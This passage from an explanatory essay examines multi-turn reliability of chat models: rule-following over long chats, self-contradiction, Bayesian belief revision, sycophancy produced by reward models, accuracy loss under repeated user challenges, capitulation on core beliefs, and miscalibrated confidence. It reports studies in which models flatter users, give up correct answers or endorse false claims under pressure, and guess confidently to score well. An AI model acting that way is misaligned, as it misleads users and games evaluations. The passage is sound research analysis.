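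In one example, GPT-5.4 received the rule about the $50 limit and eight turns later recommended headphones costing $349. The seven models failed 79 times, and in 70 of those cases (the 88.6% mentioned earlier) they could still state the rule they had just broken. This suggests that forgetting was not the main cause. The rule was still in the transcript, but it had too little influence on the reply.

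As with the word "dreamt" in Elga and Rayo's example, the information was available for listing the instructions but not for recommending headphones. Repeating the rule at every turn recovered 62% of the lost compliance on average. The models could usually state the rule without the repetition, so repeating it probably gave the rule more weight rather than restored a lost memory.

Compliance barely declined with length in the main test. The models followed both the rule and the immediate request 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a small follow-up with three models, compliance fell further in longer conversations, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. Another follow-up left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model, and used only rules about numbers, format and logic. The other six models complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and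 90.3% at turn 50. All five failures on number rules at turn 50 involved counting something within the reply, which a model can also get wrong in a short conversation.

The general finding that models can break rules they can still state is more secure than the exact figures, including the 88.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. One gives GPT-5.4-mini an overall score of 98.4%, but its scores for the five kinds of rule in another table average 89.0%. In a smaller check with ten tests per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its rule only once and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, although both could usually state the rules they broke in the main test. In one case, Claude obeyed a rule but refused to say what it was, so some apparent failures of memory may be refusals to reveal instructions.

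The same method could show what went wrong in the coat example. Researchers could make three copies of the conversation just before the user asks what to pack, and ask a different question in each: which city the model had said was further north, which city is further north, and what to pack. If the model had forgotten its earlier answer, it should get the first question wrong. If it answered "Rome" to both direct questions but still put New York further north when discussing coats, both its earlier answer and the correct fact would have been available, but neither would have determined what it wrote.

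### Measuring and detecting contradictions

Few experiments measure how often models contradict themselves as conversations grow longer. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models that users talk to aloud. People recorded conversations of three to eight turns, trying to make a model fail. In 117 of these conversations, they tried to make it go back, without good reason, on something it had said, often by questioning a correct answer. The researchers then gave the same conversations to other models and graded only the final reply. The models passed 33.3% of these tests when the user's speech was short and 20.0% when it lasted three to five minutes.

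The researchers kept conversations that had already caused a failure, so the low scores don't measure how often voice models contradict themselves in ordinary use. The drop in scores as recordings get longer is more informative, although the longer recordings may also have contained harder tests. Speech also takes many more tokens than the same words in writing, so a few minutes of audio may be comparable to a much longer written chat.

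A separate program could look for contradictions after each reply. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, describe one that uses a language model to break a reply into claims, then checks each claim against a reference document and a list of claims from earlier turns. The program adds claims that pass the check to the list, along with opinions, because a later reply might contradict them. The list works rather like Hamblin's commitment store. Lewis and colleagues report that giving the checker this kind of dialogue context substantially improved its detection of contradictions.

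But the list leaves out claims that the checker can't confirm. If a model made an unsupported claim and later denied it, the checker could mark both statements as unsupported without detecting the conflict. It would catch the mistake about the coat if its reference document gave the two latitudes, because "Rome is further north" would already be on the list.

Contradictions are also hard to detect because they are rare. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 140 conversations and agreed on only 8 that contradicted the reference document or an earlier fact. The sample was supposed to contain more, because it included 20 conversations in which Lewis and colleagues' program, running on DeepSeek-V3, had flagged a contradiction. The students apparently confirmed fewer than half of those.

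When contradictions are this rare, even a fairly accurate checker would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of other claims. If 9 of 1,000 claims are contradictions, it would flag about 8 of them and about 50 consistent claims, so only about one flag in seven would be right. A chat model that corrected itself after every flag would usually be changing a consistent claim.

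## How models change their minds when challenged

When a user tells a chat model that it is wrong, the model has a reason to check its answer. The reason may be weak, because some people object mainly to mistakes while others object to whatever they don't like. To judge whether a model gives in too easily, we need to know how much a reasonable person would change their mind in its place.

### Rules for revising beliefs

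The best-known rules for belief revision come from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Their theory, called AGM after their initials, treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. The person can expand the set by adding a sentence, contract it by giving one up, or revise it by adding a sentence that may conflict with the others and removing enough of them to keep the set consistent.

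AGM's main rules for revision are roughly these:

- The person believes the new sentence afterwards.
- If the new sentence doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the person adds it and gives nothing up.
- The resulting beliefs are consistent, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- Two logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result.

If *K* is the set of beliefs and *p* is the new sentence, a revision has two steps:

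revised *K* = (*K* contracted to remove not-*p*) + *p*

The contraction can take more than deleting one sentence, because other beliefs may still imply it. Suppose a woman believes that Rome is at 42 degrees north, that New York is at 41, and that a city at a higher latitude is further north. Together these imply that Rome is further north than New York. If she accepts that New York is further north, she has to give up at least one of the three. Under AGM, she should give up the least entrenched one, meaning the one she is most willing to lose. She would probably decide that she had misremembered a latitude before she changed her mind about what "north" means.

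In AGM's terms, the model in the coat example expanded its claims when it should have revised them.

AGM's first rule assumes the person has accepted the new sentence, so we can't use it to decide whether a model should believe a user who objects. That depends on how likely the user is to be right.

### How much an objection should count

Bayes' rule says how a credence should change when something new happens. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.95 to Rome being further north, and the user replies "wrong". Suppose also that this user says "wrong" to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The model's credence should become:

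(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.095 / 0.125 = 0.76

The model should be noticeably less sure but keep its answer. It might reply that it still thinks Rome is further north and offer to check the latitudes.

The calculation is simpler with odds. The objection is six times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, so it divides the odds that the answer is right by six, from 19 to 1 down to about 3.2 to 1. If the model's credence had been below 6/7, or about 86%, the same objection would have taken it below a half, and on a yes-or-no question the model should have switched. A reasonable model therefore gives up some of its guesses under mild pressure and keeps the answers it has good grounds for. To tell whether a model is too easily swayed, we need to know how sure it should have been as well as how often it changes its answers.

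The user may then say "wrong" again without giving a reason. Dividing the odds by six a second time would lower the credence to 35%, and a third time to 8%. That would be correct if three people had each looked up the cities separately. But someone who has objected once is about equally likely to object again whether they are right or wrong, so the credence should stay at 76%. If the user adds that they are reading the latitudes from an atlas, the model should take that new evidence into account.

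In most experiments on this subject, researchers challenge every answer, right or wrong, so their objections carry no information about whether an answer is correct. A model told this could ignore them. But the researchers don't tell the model, and it is reasonable to expect users to object more often to mistakes. Some loss of confidence is therefore reasonable in these experiments, though a model should not abandon a well-known fact.

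### Stubbornness and oversensitivity

In 2025 Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared models with the Bayesian standard. In one task, a model chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice from what the researchers described as another model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was neutral, and the model then made a final choice.

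Because the model was given the adviser's accuracy, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how confident it should be after the advice. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, agreement should multiply the odds that the model's answer is correct by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and disagreement should divide them by the same amount. Confidence of 80% should rise to 90% if the adviser agrees and fall to 63% if it disagrees.

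The researchers could also hide the model's first answer before it made its final choice, which is impossible with people because they would remember what they had answered. When the tested models, which included Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, could see their first answer, they were more confident in it and less likely to change it, even though seeing it gave them no new information about the city.

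The models also gave too much weight to opposing advice, and more weight to it than to supporting advice. So the same model can hold to an answer too firmly when unchallenged and still give it up too easily when challenged. The overreaction to opposing advice is hard to explain as a habit of agreeing, because a model that went along with whatever it read should have overreacted to supporting advice too. The advice also came from another model, so there was no user to please by accepting it.

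An older test, Belief-R, examined whether models revise a conclusion when new information justifies it and keep the conclusion when it doesn't. Suppose you learn that Ana has an exam, and that if she has an exam, she studies in the library. You conclude that she is in the library. Then you learn that if the library is open, she studies there, which raises the possibility that it is closed. Many people now withdraw the conclusion. If you had instead learned of another reason for her to be in the library, you would have kept the conclusion.

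Bryan Wilie and colleagues gave such problems to about 30 models in 2024. According to the summary in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), even large models did little better than chance, sometimes changing their answers too readily and sometimes refusing to change them when they should. Models that were good at withdrawing conclusions also tended to withdraw ones they should have kept. Those models are now old, so their scores don't show how current ones would do, but the trade-off is still a good reason to test for both kinds of mistake.

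### How training produces sycophancy

In post-training, people often compare two answers and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score. In the usual method, the scores *r* are chosen to make this formula fit the raters' choices:

*P*(rater prefers A to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Suppose a user has made a mistake. Answer A politely agrees with the user, and answer B corrects the mistake. A rater who doesn't know the subject may find A more pleasant and no less convincing. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

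The developers then train the chat model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this changes the odds of writing A instead of B as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp[(*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*]

The number *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If *β* is 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that had agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time would then agree about 94% of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this result, but the formula shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

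Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that assistants from several companies were sycophantic, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

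Raters' preferences are unlikely to be the only reason models back down when challenged. When someone in a written conversation says "no, that's wrong", the next line is often an apology, because people usually correct real mistakes. A model could learn to apologize from such text before raters score any of its answers. Developers also want models to accept valid corrections, and training them to do so may teach them to accept invalid ones too.

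### What repeated challenges do to accuracy

A simple calculation shows what happens when users keep challenging a model. Suppose that at each challenge 5% of right answers turn wrong and 10% of wrong answers turn right. If *a* is the share of answers that are right before a challenge, the share afterwards is:

0.95*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*)

This is a two-state Markov chain, a process that moves between two states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The share of correct answers, *a*, stops changing when as many answers turn wrong as turn right. This happens when 0.05*a* = 0.10(1 − *a*), which gives *a* as about 67%. The share approaches this level whatever its starting value.

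| Starting accuracy | After 1 challenge | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 79% | 72% | 67% |
| 40% | 44% | 55% | 61% | 67% |

A wrong answer is twice as likely to change as a right one, so repeated challenges move a model's accuracy toward two-thirds. A model that starts above that level gets worse and one that starts below it gets better, even though both respond to challenges in the same way. To stay at 95% accuracy, a model would need to be 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

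*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) measured such chains. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated one follow-up nine times, which told the model to think again, asked whether it was sure, or told it that it was wrong. They estimated the two probabilities from 80% of the questions and used the rest to check the predictions. For mathematics problems, the table compares the largest fall in accuracy over the ten answers with the long-run fall that the chain predicts, both in percentage points.

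| Challenge | GPT-4.1-nano, observed | Long run | Gemini 1.5 Flash, observed | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 5.7 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| "Are you sure?" | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
| "You are wrong" | 12.4 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |

Asking Gemini whether it was sure reduced accuracy the least over ten answers, but its predicted long-run effect is the worst. This is probably because few answers changed each time, so accuracy was still falling slowly towards a much lower level when the experiment ended. An estimate based on few changes is also less certain, and He and colleagues didn't calculate error margins, so the observed falls are safer evidence than the predicted ones.

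These models were also close to guessing. They had to reply with a single letter and no working, and GPT-4.1-nano started at about 31% on questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%. By the Bayesian standard, a model that is barely better than chance should be quick to reconsider. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are more worrying, because it could reason before answering and started at 80.4%. When He and colleagues repeatedly told it that it was wrong and reworded the question each time, its accuracy fell as low as 50.0% over six answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 89.5% to 84.1%.

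The challenge itself seems to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. When He and colleagues asked Gemini the same mathematics questions nine times without challenging it, its accuracy changed by no more than 2.8%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about two percentage points from about 10%. He and colleagues suggest that it was switching at random from wrong guesses to right ones. The chain predicts a rise like this whenever a model starts below its long-run accuracy, so higher accuracy after a challenge doesn't show that the model has thought harder.

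The chain's main weakness is that it treats every question alike. A model may be certain of one answer and guessing at another, but a single pair of probabilities averages over both. Uncertain answers will tend to change early, leaving firmer ones that rarely change.

He and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of Gemma 3 4B to predict whether it would change its answer at the next turn. After "think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.89 by the third layer, but after "you are wrong" it never rose above 0.58. A signal that appears so early in the network may reflect something simple about the transcript, such as which letter the model had just given, rather than doubt.

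### Repeating false statements

A user can also challenge a fact by repeatedly asserting its opposite. In a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this by writing 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeating them to seven models up to 50 times in the same chat. According to Financial Express, Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the statements least often, at about 0.08% of the time, and GPT-3.5 most often, at 12.3%.

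If these rates cover all 5,000 replies (50 repetitions of 100 statements), Claude affirmed a false statement about four times and GPT-3.5 about 615 times. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. Repetition also makes claims more believable to people, though it shouldn't, since the fiftieth assertion from the same person contains no more evidence than the second.

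In 34 of the 100 sequences, GPT-3.5 went back and forth, rejecting a statement, accepting it and rejecting it again. Rodriguez and colleagues call this reverberation. A model that is somewhat likely to change its answer in either direction will sometimes change it back, so reverberation doesn't require any special mechanism. In the invented chain, about 60% of right answers stay right through all ten challenges, while another 13% are right after the tenth challenge but have been wrong in between.

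Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, warns that someone relying on such a model for an important decision could get either answer depending on when they asked. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* also reports that all seven models were more likely to accept false statements about obscure subjects. We should expect this if their weights contain less information about those subjects. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade when the researchers argued with it, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that they couldn't reliably interpret.

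Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected every mistaken reply when the researchers showed them the replies again in new conversations. This suggests that the repetition had changed what the models wrote in one transcript, but that their weights still favoured the right answer.

Six of the seven models came out before 2025, and the seventh, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The low rates for the better models suggest that simple repetition was already a weak way to change a model's answers; disagreement has more effect.

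### Disputing climate science

UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey on 16 November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages. In one experiment, they challenged 15 models by disputing their correct answers or presenting them with plausible fabrications.

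The models answered simple questions correctly about 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed the right answers, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. Each of the 15 models eventually agreed with at least one false claim, though not necessarily all of them. One such claim was that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

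The most widely repeated figure is ambiguous. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report as saying that models changed position at the first mild disagreement "eight times out of 10", and describes this as the share of correct answers they abandoned. But UA.News' *UNESCO study finds AI vulnerable to climate misinformation*, which relays *The Guardian*, and IBTimes UK describe it as a share of the cases in which a right answer became wrong.

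The other figures support the second reading. If the models had abandoned eight in ten right answers at the first objection, their accuracy would have dropped from 90% to about 18%, but it fell only to between 55% and 59%. On the second reading, the first mild objection accounts for roughly 26 points of the fall and all later objections for about 7, assuming few wrong answers became right.

This pattern differs from the invented chain, in which every challenge carries the same risk. If five equally risky challenges had produced the same total loss, only about a quarter of it would have come at the first. The models in the climate experiment seem to have changed some answers at the first challenge and mostly kept the others. This is close to the Bayesian standard in one respect, since repeating an objection had little further effect. But the models should not have changed those answers at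 the first challenge, because one mild remark is poor evidence against a central finding of climate science.

The report also tested whether models could tell if new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim. Even the strongest models were right only 71–77% of the time. A model that can't do this reliably won't revise its answers well, whether or not it tends to agree with the user.

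### Challenges to core beliefs

AGM assumes that some beliefs are more entrenched than others, and Sokol and colleagues tested whether this is true of models. They call a belief core if many others depend on it. You may be certain of what you ate for breakfast, but that belief isn't core, because very little else would have to change if you turned out to be wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine pictured beliefs as a web, in which revising a belief near the centre means changing many more of the others than revising one at the edge. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared the most basic beliefs to the hinges on which a door turns, because we have to leave them in place to question anything else.

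Sokol and colleagues chose five propositions: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution happened, astronauts landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They consider the one about Madrid the least central. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

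Each conversation began with a false claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then used up to 20 challenges of four kinds:

- They questioned whether a system that learned everything from text could know anything.
- They appealed to friendship and trust, and asked the model to believe the user instead of its training data.
- They took something the model had conceded, such as that it can't be certain, and applied it to the proposition.
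- They criticised the way the model was arguing instead of answering what it said.

None of these challenges is evidence about the shape of the Earth or the capital of Spain. A sceptic can make the same argument about training data whether the Earth is round or flat, so by Bayes' rule the argument gives no reason to prefer either view. A model also cannot consistently respond to general doubt by becoming equally unsure of everything. If it gave a credence of 0.5 to each of Madrid, Barcelona and Seville being Spain's only capital, its credences would add up to 1.5, but they should total at most 1 because no more than one of the three claims can be true.

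Sokol and colleagues found at least one way to make every model they tested capitulate. All eight of the October models gave way on all five propositions, typically after three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough. The February models were harder to persuade. Some, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted appeals to trust, pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning, and were willing to let the conversation stall. They remained vulnerable to arguments about whether they could know anything. They accepted a general point about the limits of their training, applied it to the claim, and then withdrew the claim. When a model still held out, criticizing how it argued eventually worked.

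The way Sokol and colleagues counted makes this result weaker than it may sound. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a capitulation if the model gave way in any run. If a model had a 1% chance of giving way at each turn, its chance of doing so at least once in five runs of 20 turns would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real runs weren't independent, since the researchers set the temperature to zero, but a model that gave way in one run was still counted the same as one that gave way in all five. They acknowledge this and don't report how often models gave way.

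The researchers also counted a model as capitulating if it openly suspended judgment. Declining to say whether the Earth is round is a bad answer, but saying that it is flat is much worse. The description of the method is also inconsistent. One passage says every conversation continued for all 20 turns, and another says the researchers stopped as soon as a model capitulated. If they stopped, we can't know whether the model would have recovered.

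Sokol and colleagues think the results are evidence against these propositions being core beliefs for the models. The models kept a claim while they could answer the objections to it and gave it up when they couldn't. The researchers argue that people would behave differently, since few can refute a determined sceptic but most would still believe that two and two make four. They acknowledge that this difference is untested, because they didn't put any people through the same conversations.

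They also observe, in support, that no model at the point of capitulation kept its belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. This is true by definition, because a model that had done so wouldn't have counted as capitulating. Some models probably did take that position earlier in the conversation. One of the challenges is aimed at a speaker who concedes that it doesn't strictly know the claim but still treats it as reliable, and there would have been little need for that challenge if no model had responded that way.

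The models may also have been playing along. After an appeal to trust, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described a world where the sun moves overhead like a lamp across the ceiling of a huge room. That reads more like a story than a scientific opinion. Sokol and colleagues excluded replies that the model presented as hypothetical, but a model can pretend without saying so. Sokol and colleagues suggest reading the model's internal states when it gives in, much as Lampinen and colleagues did with Gemma after the conversation about chakras.

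### Standing firm and accepting corrections

Developers have been training models to resist this kind of pressure. According to Sokol and colleagues, OpenAI reports that it post-trained GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, and Anthropic describes testing its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns. For Claude Opus 4.7, released too late for their experiment, Anthropic's documentation describes artificial training data meant to reduce sycophancy when users push back. This training may explain why the February models did better, but the experiment can't establish that. The climate report, published nine months after the February tests, suggests the problem persists.

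A model might also learn to resist only familiar kinds of pressure. To test for this, Sokol and colleagues propose using new arguments, new orders and propositions that developers are unlikely to have used in training. Results on different material would also help detect the problem. A researcher who tested models with false claims about films and novels writes in The Laconia Daily Sun that Claude was the most resistant, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. An older Claude model also did best in the Arizona experiment.

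A good model needs to accept valid corrections as well as resist misleading arguments. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chen and Lee (2025) tested models with both misleading and corrective arguments and found that models can struggle with both tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions was only 27.32% under sustained misleading persuasion. Tan and colleagues also report that newer open models were becoming more sycophantic.

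Users can't easily make up for this by asking a model to reconsider. CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* reports a survey on what happened when people tried this. In it, 40% said the new answer felt about the same, 26% couldn't tell which answer was right, and 8% said the new one was worse.

The invented chain shows why making a model more stubborn in general would be a poor remedy. Suppose a developer halves both probabilities, so that each challenge turns 2.5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. A model that starts at 95% would still be right about 80% of the time after ten challenges, instead of 72%, but its accuracy would keep falling towards the same 67%. To raise that limit, the developer has to increase the second probability relative to the first, by making the model better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

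## Why contradictions are stated with confidence

The model in the travel example puts Rome north of New York and later puts New York north of Rome, without writing "probably" either time. How confident a model's answer sounds is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right, and researchers have measured the mismatch.

### Three things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to an answer, the number it outputs when asked how sure it is, or how assured its wording sounds.

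On a multiple-choice question, the answer's probability is the probability of the token for the chosen letter. For longer answers, researchers often use a kind of average over the *n* tokens:

confidence = exp{[log *P*(*w*₁) + … + log *P*(*w*ₙ)]/*n*}

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, its confidence is about 0.87. This number depends partly on phrasing, as we saw with "By latitude, Rome". Researchers therefore sometimes show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to "true".

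A model generates a stated confidence, such as "95%", the same way it generates the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express certainty without learning how often those people are right. This is a reason to doubt a model's stated confidence, but it doesn't prove that the confidence is unreliable, because training could also teach a model to connect expressions of certainty with accuracy.

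The same model can show different levels of confidence in its words, its numerical ratings, and its decisions about whether to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale. When it could show doubt by declining to answer, it failed to decline 27% of the time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3–9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

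### How researchers measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its claims at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check this, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows an invented set of 200 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
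| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(50 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 100 × 15)/200 = 10 points

A model can have no calibration error and still be unhelpful. This one was right 72.5% of the time overall, so it could have stated 72.5% confidence for every answer and been perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't have told its right answers from its wrong ones. Stating the same confidence every time would not have earned it a perfect Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

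### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to its answers closely matched their accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a similar change in four families of small open models whose developers had published versions from different stages of post-training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points between the versions trained to imitate good answers and the later versions trained on preferences, while accuracy hardly changed.

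Most of this change seems to be exaggeration. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and training squares the odds. The probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, although the model has learned nothing new. Researchers can undo this by rescaling all the probabilities with a single number. When Moon did so, the versions from before and after preference training were about equally well calibrated. Post-training had left the models' information about which answers were likely to be right almost intact, but had made their raw probabilities too extreme.

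### How well current models are calibrated

Users can't usually see an answer's probability, so recent tests mostly ask models to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful calculation, while others were nearly impossible, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. But five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

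Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, so not every model is overconfident. On the questions meant to be unknowable, the better models' reported confidence was only 25%, but they were right much more often than that. The wrong options may have hinted at the right answer.

A model's calibration can vary greatly between tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models that search for answers, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Yet in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Most of the models tested a month earlier were overconfident,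 by up to 29 points.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained made-up claims. Two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident. Among the other models tested, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%. A single calibration figure is therefore a poor guide to how far to believe a model on a new subject.

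None of these tests involved a user who disagreed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models trivia questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. The table shows the models' calibration error, in percentage points, before and after the persuasion attempts.

| Model | Answer's probability | Stated confidence |
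|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 26.4 | 22.0 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 → 33.4 | 43.6 → 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 → 15.5 | 26.4 → 30.9 |

The error grew in every case. Llama changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and it assigned much too high a probability to the new answers. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

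Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate confidence from the models' activations. It cut Llama's error after persuasion from 26.4 to 2.3 points, but the Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. So the network probably helped more by lowering average confidence to the right level than by separating right answers from wrong ones. These are small models from 2024, so the results may not hold for the best current ones.

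### Why training leads models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. The answers contradict one another, but each is as definite as a date in an encyclopedia.

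Their explanation starts with text prediction. A model could avoid every mistake by always writing "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text. To show that a good predictor must make some mistakes, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors. Any language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that:

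error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid answers to a question and *E* is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364. The term *δ* measures a narrow kind of miscalibration, which training on text tends to make small. If a model misjudges whether such statements are valid 10% of the time, the error rate in what it writes must be at least 19.5% minus *δ*.

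Spelling follows patterns, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out without having seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how much a sample has missed altogether. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing.

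The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the errors in real text would make the problem worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 version of the theory counts a statement as true only if the training documents contain it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, so this objection applies less to it.

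Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable once post-training begins, because a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result by Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. The two groups disagree partly about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

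### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. A guess then earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a guess earns:

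0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

The model should now decline. In general, if a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing pays only when the model is more than *t* sure. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Two models that know the same things can therefore get very different scores. Suppose both know 70 answers out of 100 and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under ordinary grading, the model that admits ignorance scores 70 and the one that guesses scores about 79. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the guesser's expected score drops to 16. Kalai and colleagues want the popular benchmarks to state such a threshold in the question, because all the tests that reward guessing would outweigh one more specialised test of hallucination.

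Benchmarks affect models only through developers' choices, so this part of the argument is an inference about how companies behave. Training can also reward guessing directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a common way of training models on arithmetic problems gives zero reward to any reply that doesn't contain the right number, including "I don't know".

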